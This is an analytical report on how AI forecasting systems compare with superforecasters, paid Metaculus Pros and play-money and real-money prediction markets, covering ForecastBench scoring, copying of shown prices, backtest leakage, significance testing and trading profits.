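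ForecastBench compares the superforecasters with market prices from 2024 and the AI systems with prices from 2026, and it is less clear which group this difference favors. The AI systems face a harder test than the superforecasters did if prices have become more accurate, perhaps because AI systems now trade, but an easier one if more of the questions now come from neglected markets.

Good Judgment also doubts that market questions differ much from dataset questions. It cites market questions about whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Historical data helps in forecasting both, so an AI could do well on them without much skill at judging unprecedented events.

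The Institute announced a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026, which would address the age of the existing ones. Its results do not appear to be out yet. On November 19, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still cited the July announcement for the claim that AI equals or beats top human performance. Cassi's system first passed the superforecasters on market questions on June 29, and it led them by 76.6 to 75.6 in the latest detailed standings, from August 10.

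Live contests avoid the problem of an old human baseline. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the Pro forecasters' lead over the best bots in that summer's Metaculus contest was too small to be statistically significant.

### What the shown price is worth

Good Judgment's most important objection to the validity of the market scores is that models can copy the prices they are given. Bastani and colleagues had reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it received. GPT-4.5 submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and the median gap between its forecast and the price was half a percentage point. They called this copying a shortcut that reveals little about a model's abilities.

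For ForecastBench, the Institute gives its baseline models the same questions with and without the market price. Dominus compared 2,916 matched pairs and found that seeing the price improved the index in 29 of the 30 runs, by a median of 15.7 points. The next table compares these results with the scores of the market prices themselves.

| Forecast on market questions, August 2026 | Brier Index |
|---|---|
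| Baseline models without the shown price (median) | 51.5 |
| Baseline models with the shown price (median) | 68.1 |
| Shown price, submitted unchanged | 70.9 |
| Due-date price, submitted unchanged | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The baseline models did little better than always answering 50% when they weren't given the market price. When they were given the price, they would have done better by repeating it, so their adjustments made the forecasts less accurate on average. A developer who reported only the score of 68.1 would mostly be reporting the accuracy of other people's forecasts.

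The shown price scores 70.93 under the same formula that gives superforecasters 75.6. The shown price is on average 0.0076 worse than the due-date price, so someone who submits the shown price can expect an adjusted score of +0.0076. Adding the anchor gives 0.0845, and 100 × (1 − √0.0845) is 70.93.

For an AI with web access, the fairer standard is 72.26, the score of the due-date market price. Dominus treats 70.93 as the score for adding nothing and says that copying can't reach 72.26, which is right for a model that sees only the prompt. But tournament entrants can use tools, and Bastani and colleagues point out that a model could do better than copying the shown price by checking the current one when it submits. Cassi's system scores 4.3 points above 72.26, and the superforecasters score 3.3 points above it.

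It is hard to tell from an AI's forecasts alone whether it copied market prices. Dominus found that one anonymous entry among the top 30 came within half a percentage point of a market price on 67% of its questions, and another did so on 58%. But about half of all market questions have prices within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%. If the price of an unlikely event is 1%, an AI that independently arrives at 1% will look as if it copied the price.

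The superforecasters also had the market price for all 90 market questions in their set, and one wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right". Their score, like the AI's, therefore measures what they added to a crowd forecast rather than how well they would have done without one.

### Testing 527 entries against the market

Dominus's article is a pseudonymous forum post, but much of it can be checked. Bastani and colleagues confirm how old the shown price is, that ForecastBench uses the market's error to adjust scores, and that it weights the two kinds of question equally. The formula also reproduces the superforecasters' published scores in April and August. The significance tests are Dominus's own, run on the Institute's public data.

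For each of 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, Dominus drew 2,000 random samples of its questions, with repeats allowed, and recalculated its average adjusted score each time. If nearly all of the recalculated averages were above zero, the entry was probably worse than the market.

Running hundreds of tests produces some false positives. Dominus controlled for this with the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which requires stronger evidence when few entries stand out and is designed to keep false positives to about 5% of the results it accepts. After this correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none were significantly better.

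Adjusted scores compare each entry with the due-date price, which was newer and more accurate than the price the entry was shown, so the post's opening is wrong to say that these entries lost to the price they were given. The number of entries significantly worse than the shown price may be lower than 442. Of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, 204 scored no higher than the shown price and 239 no higher than the due-date price. Roughly a quarter therefore did better than copying the shown price would have, although luck could explain many of those results.

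The distinction matters less for the finding that nobody beat the market. Cassi's margin would grow from 0.022 to about 0.030 if it were measured against the shown price, and its p-value would be roughly 0.0004 if the uncertainty stayed the same. The best of 527 entries needs a p-value below about 0.0001 to pass the correction for multiple comparisons by itself, so Cassi would probably still fail unless several other entries did almost as well.

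Dominus also argues that Cassi's system and the superforecasters should be tested without correction, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. By that test, both beat the due-date price, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. The argument works for the superforecasters, whom the Institute chose as its human standard in 2024. It is weaker for Cassi's system, which the Institute singled out for its high ranking on market questions, because the August test reused many of the results behind that ranking. A fair test would use only questions that resolved after the July announcement.

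The superforecasters' questions were also harder than average for the market, which could have made its price easier to beat. Dominus found that strong forecasters beat the market by more when its price was near 50% than when it was near 0 or 100%. Adjusting for this changed the superforecasters' margin only from 0.0173 to 0.0179, so the set of questions they answered does not seem to explain their success.

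*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026), a second analysis of the same public data, tests whether AI forecasts contain information that the price lacks. It measures how much better outcomes can be predicted from the shown price and the AI's forecast together than from the price alone. An AI that copies the price adds nothing by this measure, but one that is less accurate than the price can still add something if it makes different mistakes.

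Adding a forecast to the market price always seems to help a little, even if the forecast is noise. With N questions, the expected false gain is about 1 ÷ (2N) in log score, or 0.002 for 250 questions. After subtracting this, Vaticinus Research found an average gain of 0.0012 from the baseline models across 25 rounds, and newer models did no better than older ones. The superforecasters' gain in the 2024 round was 0.091. If the probability of what happened was 60% based on the price alone, a gain of 0.0012 would raise it to 60.1%, and a gain of 0.091 to about 66%.

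These results apply mainly to models that the Institute runs with simple prompts. Outside teams' systems, many of which use search tools, gained more on average (0.004), but most of that gain came from a single round. Vaticinus Research develops forecasting systems, and its human result comes from only 56 questions. Its analysis supports the view that giving a model the price improves its score mostly by moving its forecasts towards the price, but provides little evidence about Cassi's system.

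The two analyses also differ on how far the superforecasters beat the market. Vaticinus Research gives Brier scores of 0.087 for the superforecaster median and 0.131 for the market price, a lead of 0.044, compared with 0.017 in Dominus's analysis. The age of the price probably explains most of the difference, since Dominus used the price on the due date and Vaticinus used the shown price, which was ten days older. Part of the larger lead may therefore come from news that the superforecasters could read but that was published too late to affect the shown price.

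### Play-money and real-money questions compared

ForecastBench could directly test whether betting real money makes a crowd harder to beat. If real money makes prices more accurate, the same AI should do better against Manifold's prices than against Polymarket's. Halawi and colleagues' 2024 results fit this pattern.

The Institute's announcements combine all four platforms into one market score. The closest thing to a published breakdown is a chart in Murphy's paper, which shows scores by platform for Cassi's system, the crowd forecast and Murphy's own AI system, which searches the web and keeps a running summary of its evidence. Murphy does not test whether the AI's margin differs between platforms, and nobody else seems to have published such a test.

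Murphy's sample was too small to show whether the system's lead over the crowd differed between Manifold and Polymarket. Across all 200 market questions, the system had a Brier score of 0.026 and the crowd forecast 0.034, a difference that chance could explain. All of that lead came from one of the two rounds. If the system's score differences varied as much from question to question as the superforecasters' did, comparing its lead on 44 Manifold questions with its lead on 126 Polymarket questions would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.022, nearly three times its overall lead.

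The full public data could be used to detect much smaller differences in margin. If the 3,175 resolved questions have the same mix of platforms as Murphy's, about 700 come from Manifold and 2,000 from Polymarket. That would be enough to detect a difference of about 0.008 for an AI that answered nearly all of them, but a recent entry such as Cassi's has answered far fewer.

A larger margin on Manifold would not prove that play money was the cause, because the platforms also differ in topics and trading activity. A cleaner test would use questions matched across the platforms, hide the prices from the AI, and compare its one forecast for each question with both platforms' prices.

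Until someone does this, the mix of platforms also leaves some doubt about the comparison between AI and superforecasters. If Manifold supplied a larger share of the questions in 2024 than it does now, and its prices are easier to beat, then the superforecasters achieved their margin against a weaker market than Cassi's system did. Dominus's adjustment for harder questions would not correct for this, because it grouped questions by how close their prices were to 50%, not by platform.

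## AI results against professional forecasters and real-money markets

If stakes make people harder to beat, AI should do worse against paid professionals and real-money prices than against crowds that play for points. ForecastBench compares today's AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024. In six seasons since then, Metaculus has made a more direct comparison by paying Pro forecasters to answer the same questions as AI bots in the same season.

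### Live contests against paid Pros

Metaculus runs FutureEval, a series of forecasting tournaments for AI bots. In the spring 2026 season, it scored 173 bots on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Outside developers competed for $50,000. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots could not see their forecasts.

Metaculus compares a Pro team with a team of ten bots. It combines each team's forecasts the same way, using the median on yes/no questions, so neither team gains from a better formula. It picks the bots by their results on questions the Pros did not answer, so a bot can't join the team through lucky guesses on the questions used in the comparison.

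The measure is a head-to-head version of the peer score:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability).

Both teams' probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. If the Pros give an event an 80% chance and the bots give it 70%, the bots score −13 if the event happens and +41 if it does not.

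| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% range | Bots' probability where the Pros gave 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 62.5% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 64.0% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 58.6% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −7 to 6 | 69.8% |

The last column shows each average as an equivalent yes/no forecast. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots' score was equivalent to giving 57% to an outcome that the Pros gave 70%. By summer 2026, the difference was less than one percentage point.

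The improvement of about 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026 is far too large to attribute easily to chance. The series has no score for the second half of 2025, so it does not show whether the bots improved suddenly or gradually. Wilson reports that the one-point change from spring to summer could easily be due to chance (p = 0.784).

The summer score is the closest to zero but less precise than the spring score. Its p-value of 0.935 implies the range of −7 to 6 in the table, so the bots may have been clearly worse or clearly better than the Pros. Confirming even the spring lead of 1.25 points would take about 1,650 questions if scores varied as much as they did that season.

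In spring, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The two teams might have ranked differently under a Brier score, which penalizes confident mistakes less.

The result also varied by question type. The bots averaged −2.5 on 63 yes/no questions and −5.0 on nine multiple-choice questions, but +3.5 on 21 numeric ones. Metaculus warns that these samples are small. Still, market comparisons use yes/no questions, and on those the Pros' spring lead was twice their overall lead.

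Only a team of the best bots reached parity with the Pros. On its own, the top spring bot would have scored −4.5 against the Pro team. Nine of the ten Pros outranked every bot on an individual leaderboard in spring, but only four did in summer. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.1, close to the scores of the selected bot teams in 2024.

Metaculus also runs its own bots, which use different models with the same prompt and a news search. The spring tournament was the first in the series in which none of these bots reached the top ten. The best used GPT-5.1 and finished in the top 20. Outside developers may have gained from additions such as several search tools and repeated forecasts, and a standard model with a simple prompt would probably have trailed the Pros by more.

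The Pros' results may not represent unaided human judgment. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, says that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. Good Judgment adds that Metaculus's contest questions are all short-term, which limits what they show about forecasts for years ahead.

### The Metaculus Cups

In the Metaculus Cup, bots compete with anyone who wants to enter. People forecast about 50 questions over a season for a share of $5,000. Bots cannot win prizes, according to Metaculus.

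According to Astral Codex Ten, people took the first two places in the spring 2026 Cup, and a bot from the forecasting company Preseen came third. Metaculus users forecast a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup. On August 20, with the contest still running, a bot called laertes led with 661 points, ahead of a person with 621. Bots held five of the top ten places.

These standings depend heavily on luck. Only two of the people in the spring top ten were also in the top ten partway through the summer, and another Preseen bot had fallen to 40th. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares the Cups to exhibition matches and does not treat them as proof that AI equals human forecasters.

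A high rank among all entrants can also reflect how many questions a forecaster answers. One of Metaculus's own bots, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, ranked 33rd in the spring Cup both against 1,130 people and against only the 54 of them who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions. Everyone who beat it was therefore among those 54, and including the other thousand or so people made its rank look more impressive.

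The fall Cup runs until January 1, 2027. Metaculus will add $2,500 to the $5,000 pool if its crowd forecast beats guest forecaster Kiko Llaneras. Even with the larger pool, most entrants would earn little for an evening's research.

### One system against two kinds of price

In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), Alur, Stadie and colleagues at an AI lab within the hedge fund Bridgewater tested one AI system on ForecastBench and on a separate set of heavily traded markets. In their system, several AI agents search the news independently and each produces a forecast. A supervising agent looks for disagreements, runs further searches to settle them, and produces a single probability. A final statistical correction moves that probability away from 50%, because language models tend to give probabilities that are too close to 50%.

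For the market test, Alur and colleagues used 322 questions on politics, economics and technology that resolved in April and May 2025. The questions came from a public platform that the paper doesn't name. Contracts were traded on it, which suggests it was a real-money exchange. The system forecast each question on five dates, for a total of 1,610 forecasts.

| Forecast | ForecastBench market questions (76) | All questions in the 2024 ForecastBench round (498) | Heavily traded markets (322) |
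|---|---|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster | 0.0753 | 0.1076 | 0.1258 |
| Superforecasters | 0.0740 | 0.1110 | No forecasts |
| Market price | 0.0965 | No price for most questions | 0.1106 |
| OpenAI's o3 model | 0.1096 | 0.1221 | 0.1324 |

The AIA Forecaster roughly matched the superforecasters. It beat the ForecastBench prices, which came from a mixture of play-money, real-money and polling platforms, by 0.021, but lost to more heavily traded prices by 0.015. These results seem to fit what defenders of real money would predict.

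But the ForecastBench test was easier for other reasons. The system saw the market price there, and its error rose from 0.075 to 0.085 without it, which reduces its lead over the price to 0.011. That price was also probably about ten days old, so the system may have had newer information.

The sample of 76 questions is also small. If score differences have a standard deviation of 0.10, the margin of error on those questions is about 0.022, which is larger than the lead. On 322 questions it is about 0.011, even if the five forecasts on each question are no more informative than one. The loss to the heavily traded prices is therefore better established than the win.

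The o3 model's results help check whether the prices were much harder to beat in the second test. o3 trailed the price by 0.013 on ForecastBench and by 0.022 on the heavily traded markets, a difference of only 0.009. The AIA Forecaster's result relative to the price worsened by 0.036. Most of that decline therefore seems to come from something that helped the AIA Forecaster more than o3 on ForecastBench, such as better searches, being shown the price or leaked information.

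Both tests were backtests, so the system may have seen information from after the forecast date. Alur and colleagues estimated that 1.65% of search results contained such leaks. On average, leaks can only have improved the system's score, so they cannot explain why it lost to the heavily traded markets. They are a bigger problem for the claim that it matched superforecasters.

The threshold for "heavily traded" was also low. A market qualified with 5,000 contracts, which would pay out at most $5,000 in total if each was worth a dollar. The test does not show how the system would have done against only the largest markets.

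The system was less accurate than the market price, but combining its forecast with the price was more accurate than using the price alone. The forecast therefore contained information or judgment that the price did not fully reflect. Alur and colleagues also ran a live test on 64 open markets in August 2025. Their system was competitive with the price, but 64 markets are too few to show which was more accurate.

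### Newer models on Polymarket and Kalshi

The AIA results come from 2025 models. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) tested newer models on 150 Polymarket and Kalshi questions that opened for the test on September 14, 2026. It excluded questions with prices below 10% or above 90%, so few of the remaining questions had a near-certain answer.

Every two days, the researchers saved what four search services returned for each question. After the events, they gave the models these results in the original order. The models had no access to later news or the market price. Four of the five models had been released before the questions were collected, and the fifth, GPT-6.1 Sol, showed no sign of having been trained on the outcomes.

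| Forecast | Brier score at the last forecast date | Average gap behind the market over all dates |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.176 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.208 | 0.018 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.217 | 0.022 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.218 | 0.028 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.220 | 0.028 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.244 | 0.046 |

Every model was significantly less accurate than the market. On the 144 questions with known outcomes, the market's first price scored 0.215, and four of the five models were no more accurate than that at the end of the test.

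The models were about as well calibrated as the market, but only half as good at separating events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Tao and colleagues used an AI judge to examine the worst failures, and it attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to missing public information as to misreading. For one album that went on to sell 61,000, traders gave a 99% chance to sales above 50,000, while every search service returned sales projections of 46,000 or less.

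Misreading was less common but sometimes severe. One question asked whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week. The models read that the canal's limits allowed at most 226, but three of them still put the chance at 43% to 60%, while the market had it at 6%.

On standard sports bets, which made up more than half the forecasts, the models came within 0.004 of the price. Most of the market's advantage came from questions about other subjects, such as album sales, review scores and awards.

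These AI systems were also simple ones that could not choose their own searches, and their developers have stronger models. Changing the search service moved Gemini's score by up to 0.043, more than the gap between the best and worst of the four models in the main comparison. The results are good evidence that a capable model with ordinary search results does not automatically match a real-money price, but they do not show what the best forecasting companies can do.

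The study also shows that a backtest can be badly misleading. Tao and colleagues repeated searches after the events, using a filter meant to exclude later pages. On a sample of 60 questions, Gemini's error with one search service fell to 0.080, from 0.224 with results saved before the outcomes. Someone who ran only the backtest could have concluded that Gemini was far better than the market.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026), a larger Polymarket study, tested six older Claude and Qwen models on about 3,000 questions without search tools. On questions that resolved after June 2025, the Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. A forecaster who gave every question the overall rate of "yes" outcomes would have scored 0.216. The study does not directly test whether AI beats traders.

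Li and colleagues did not compare the models with Polymarket's prices. Some models may also have known some answers, since the training data for Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, ran to January 2026. Still, the models' small advantage over a constant forecast suggests that models without current news are weak forecasters, as Douven also found in a comparison with Manifold.

### Federal Reserve decisions

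Forecasting interest rates tests AI against traders with far more at stake. The Financial Times compared an AI system's forecasts of US Federal Reserve decisions from November 2024 onwards with those of the market and superforecasters. Good Judgment reports that the newspaper used controls to keep the AI from learning the outcomes, and that the AI did about as well as the market.

The AI seems to have achieved this partly by consulting the market. According to its explanation for the April 2026 forecast, it relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 meeting, it cited Polymarket and FedWatch, a tool that derives probabilities from interest-rate futures.

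The superforecasters did better than the market. They gave the September 2025 rate cut a 100% chance beforehand, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s and the AI's was below 90% for a time. Good Judgment's *Featured > Alternative data* cites an earlier Financial Times finding that the superforecasters were 30% more accurate than futures markets in 2024 and 2025.

Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this result. The Fed also holds only eight scheduled meetings a year, so the AI test covers just over a dozen decisions. When an outcome is nearly certain, a large percentage advantage can reflect a tiny difference in error. A 92% forecast of the September cut would have had a squared error of 0.0064, compared with zero for a 100% forecast.

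### Trading profit as a test

A developer who thinks an AI is better than the market can let it trade. This avoids two problems with accuracy scores, because an AI earns nothing by repeating the market price and cannot see the outcome in advance when it trades live. The AI also has to find someone willing to take the other side of each bet.

Trading costs make the test harder. Suppose an AI correctly forecasts that an event has a 64% chance. Other traders will buy a YES share for 58 cents or sell one for 62 cents, so the midpoint price is 60%. If the fee is 1.5 cents, the AI pays 63.5 cents for a share worth 64 cents on average. Its forecast is 4 percentage points more accurate than the midpoint price, but its expected profit is less than 1%.

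An AI can also make money while being less accurate than the market overall, because it can choose its bets. Suppose its average Brier score is 0.15 on 90 questions where the market's is 0.12. On ten others, the market price is stuck at 40%, while the AI correctly forecasts a 60% chance. Its expected score over all 100 questions is 0.159, worse than the market's 0.136. But if it trades only on those ten questions, it pays 40 cents for shares worth an expected 60 cents.

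Tao and colleagues simulated trading with realistic costs. Each model bought $1 of the side it favored whenever its forecast differed from the quoted price by more than 5 percentage points. All four models tested this way lost money when they sold at the next forecast date, and three of the losses were statistically significant. Prices tended to move further from the models' forecasts, which suggests that traders were usually right to disagree.

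In another version, Gemini could see the prices and decide when to trade. Its forecasts improved by 0.018 but remained 0.010 less accurate than the market, and it made no significant profit. Combining the models' forecasts with the market price was not more accurate than using the price alone. That differs from the AIA result, perhaps because the AIA Forecaster did more thorough research.

Some developers describe much better results. One startup founder told Astral Codex Ten that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Astral Codex Ten believes the founder but cites no audited trading records.

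Luck could explain a large gain. Turning $35 into $2 million takes almost 16 doublings. A gambler who bet everything on each flip of a fair coin would have a 1 in 65,536 chance of winning 16 times in a row. If 3.1 million people tried, one for each wallet in Hosseinzadeh's Polymarket data, about 47 would succeed.

If the $2 million came from thousands of small, independent bets, luck would be a much less likely explanation. A complete list of trades, including those from abandoned accounts, would help settle this. Researchers could then apply the test that Gomez-Cram's team used to separate skill from luck on Polymarket.

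Even a skillful profit need not come from better forecasting. A bot that reads an official announcement a few seconds before other traders can profit from speed alone. A bot can also profit from arbitrage, which requires no opinion about the event. For example, it can buy YES for 45 cents on one exchange and NO on the same event for 52 cents on another. It pays 97 cents for a pair that returns a dollar whatever the outcome, provided both exchanges resolve the question the same way.

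The size of the bets matters as well. The founder told Astral Codex Ten that the AI could not repeat its success with the $2 million, because it had already taken most of the easy money and similar AIs were now competing for the rest. This suggests that it exploited errors in small or neglected markets. Such profits would show that AI can find bad prices in real-money markets, as it can on Manifold, but not that it can beat the prices in markets that attract the most informed traders.

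Preseen's bot has also won Market Pulse, a Metaculus tournament on financial questions. This is better evidence of forecasting skill than a private report of trading profits, because Metaculus publicly scores the bot's forecasts against those of other entrants. However, a single tournament win can reflect luck.

### Results by type of rival

The next table compares AI results with different kinds of human forecasts. Margins are differences in Brier score unless the table gives another unit, and a positive margin means the AI did better.

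| Rival | Rival's stakes | AI tested | Date | AI's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold prices | Play money | Halawi's system | 2024 | −0.019 |
| Polymarket prices | Traders' own money | Halawi's system | 2024 | −0.045 |
| ForecastBench prices | Mixed | AIA Forecaster | 2025 system, 2024 questions | +0.021 |
| Superforecasters on ForecastBench | Professional reputation | AIA Forecaster | 2025 system, 2024 questions | +0.003 |
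| Heavily traded markets | Probably traders' own money | AIA Forecaster | 2025 | −0.015 |
| Federal Reserve markets | Traders' own money | Financial Times system | Decisions from November 2024 | About level |
| Metaculus Cup entrants | Share of $5,000 | Individual bots | Spring 2026 | Best bot third |
| Metaculus Pros | Pay and reputation | Team of ten bots | Summer 2026 | −0.26 points |
| Polymarket and Kalshi prices | Traders' own money | Five models with saved search results | September 2026 | −0.018 to −0.046 |

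Halawi's system and the AIA Forecaster both did worse against real-money or heavily traded prices than against their other price benchmark. The age of the model cannot explain the difference, because each comparison uses one system. The choice of questions could explain it, because neither system was compared with both kinds of price on the same questions.

In 2026, bots nearly tied with the Pros in spring and summer, but newer models clearly lost to market prices in September. Model age doesn't explain this, since newer models should do better. A more likely explanation is that the Pros faced a selected team of specialized systems, while the traders faced single models that could not run their own searches. The questions also differed, and the September set excluded most easy ones.

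Two sets of questions allow a direct comparison between an AI, a market and superforecasters. On ForecastBench's 76 market questions, the AIA Forecaster and the superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and both had a lower error than the market price. On the Federal Reserve decisions, the AI tied with the market, and the superforecasters did better than both. Both sets are small, but the market was not the most accurate forecaster in either, even though many of its traders, unlike the superforecasters, had their own money at risk.
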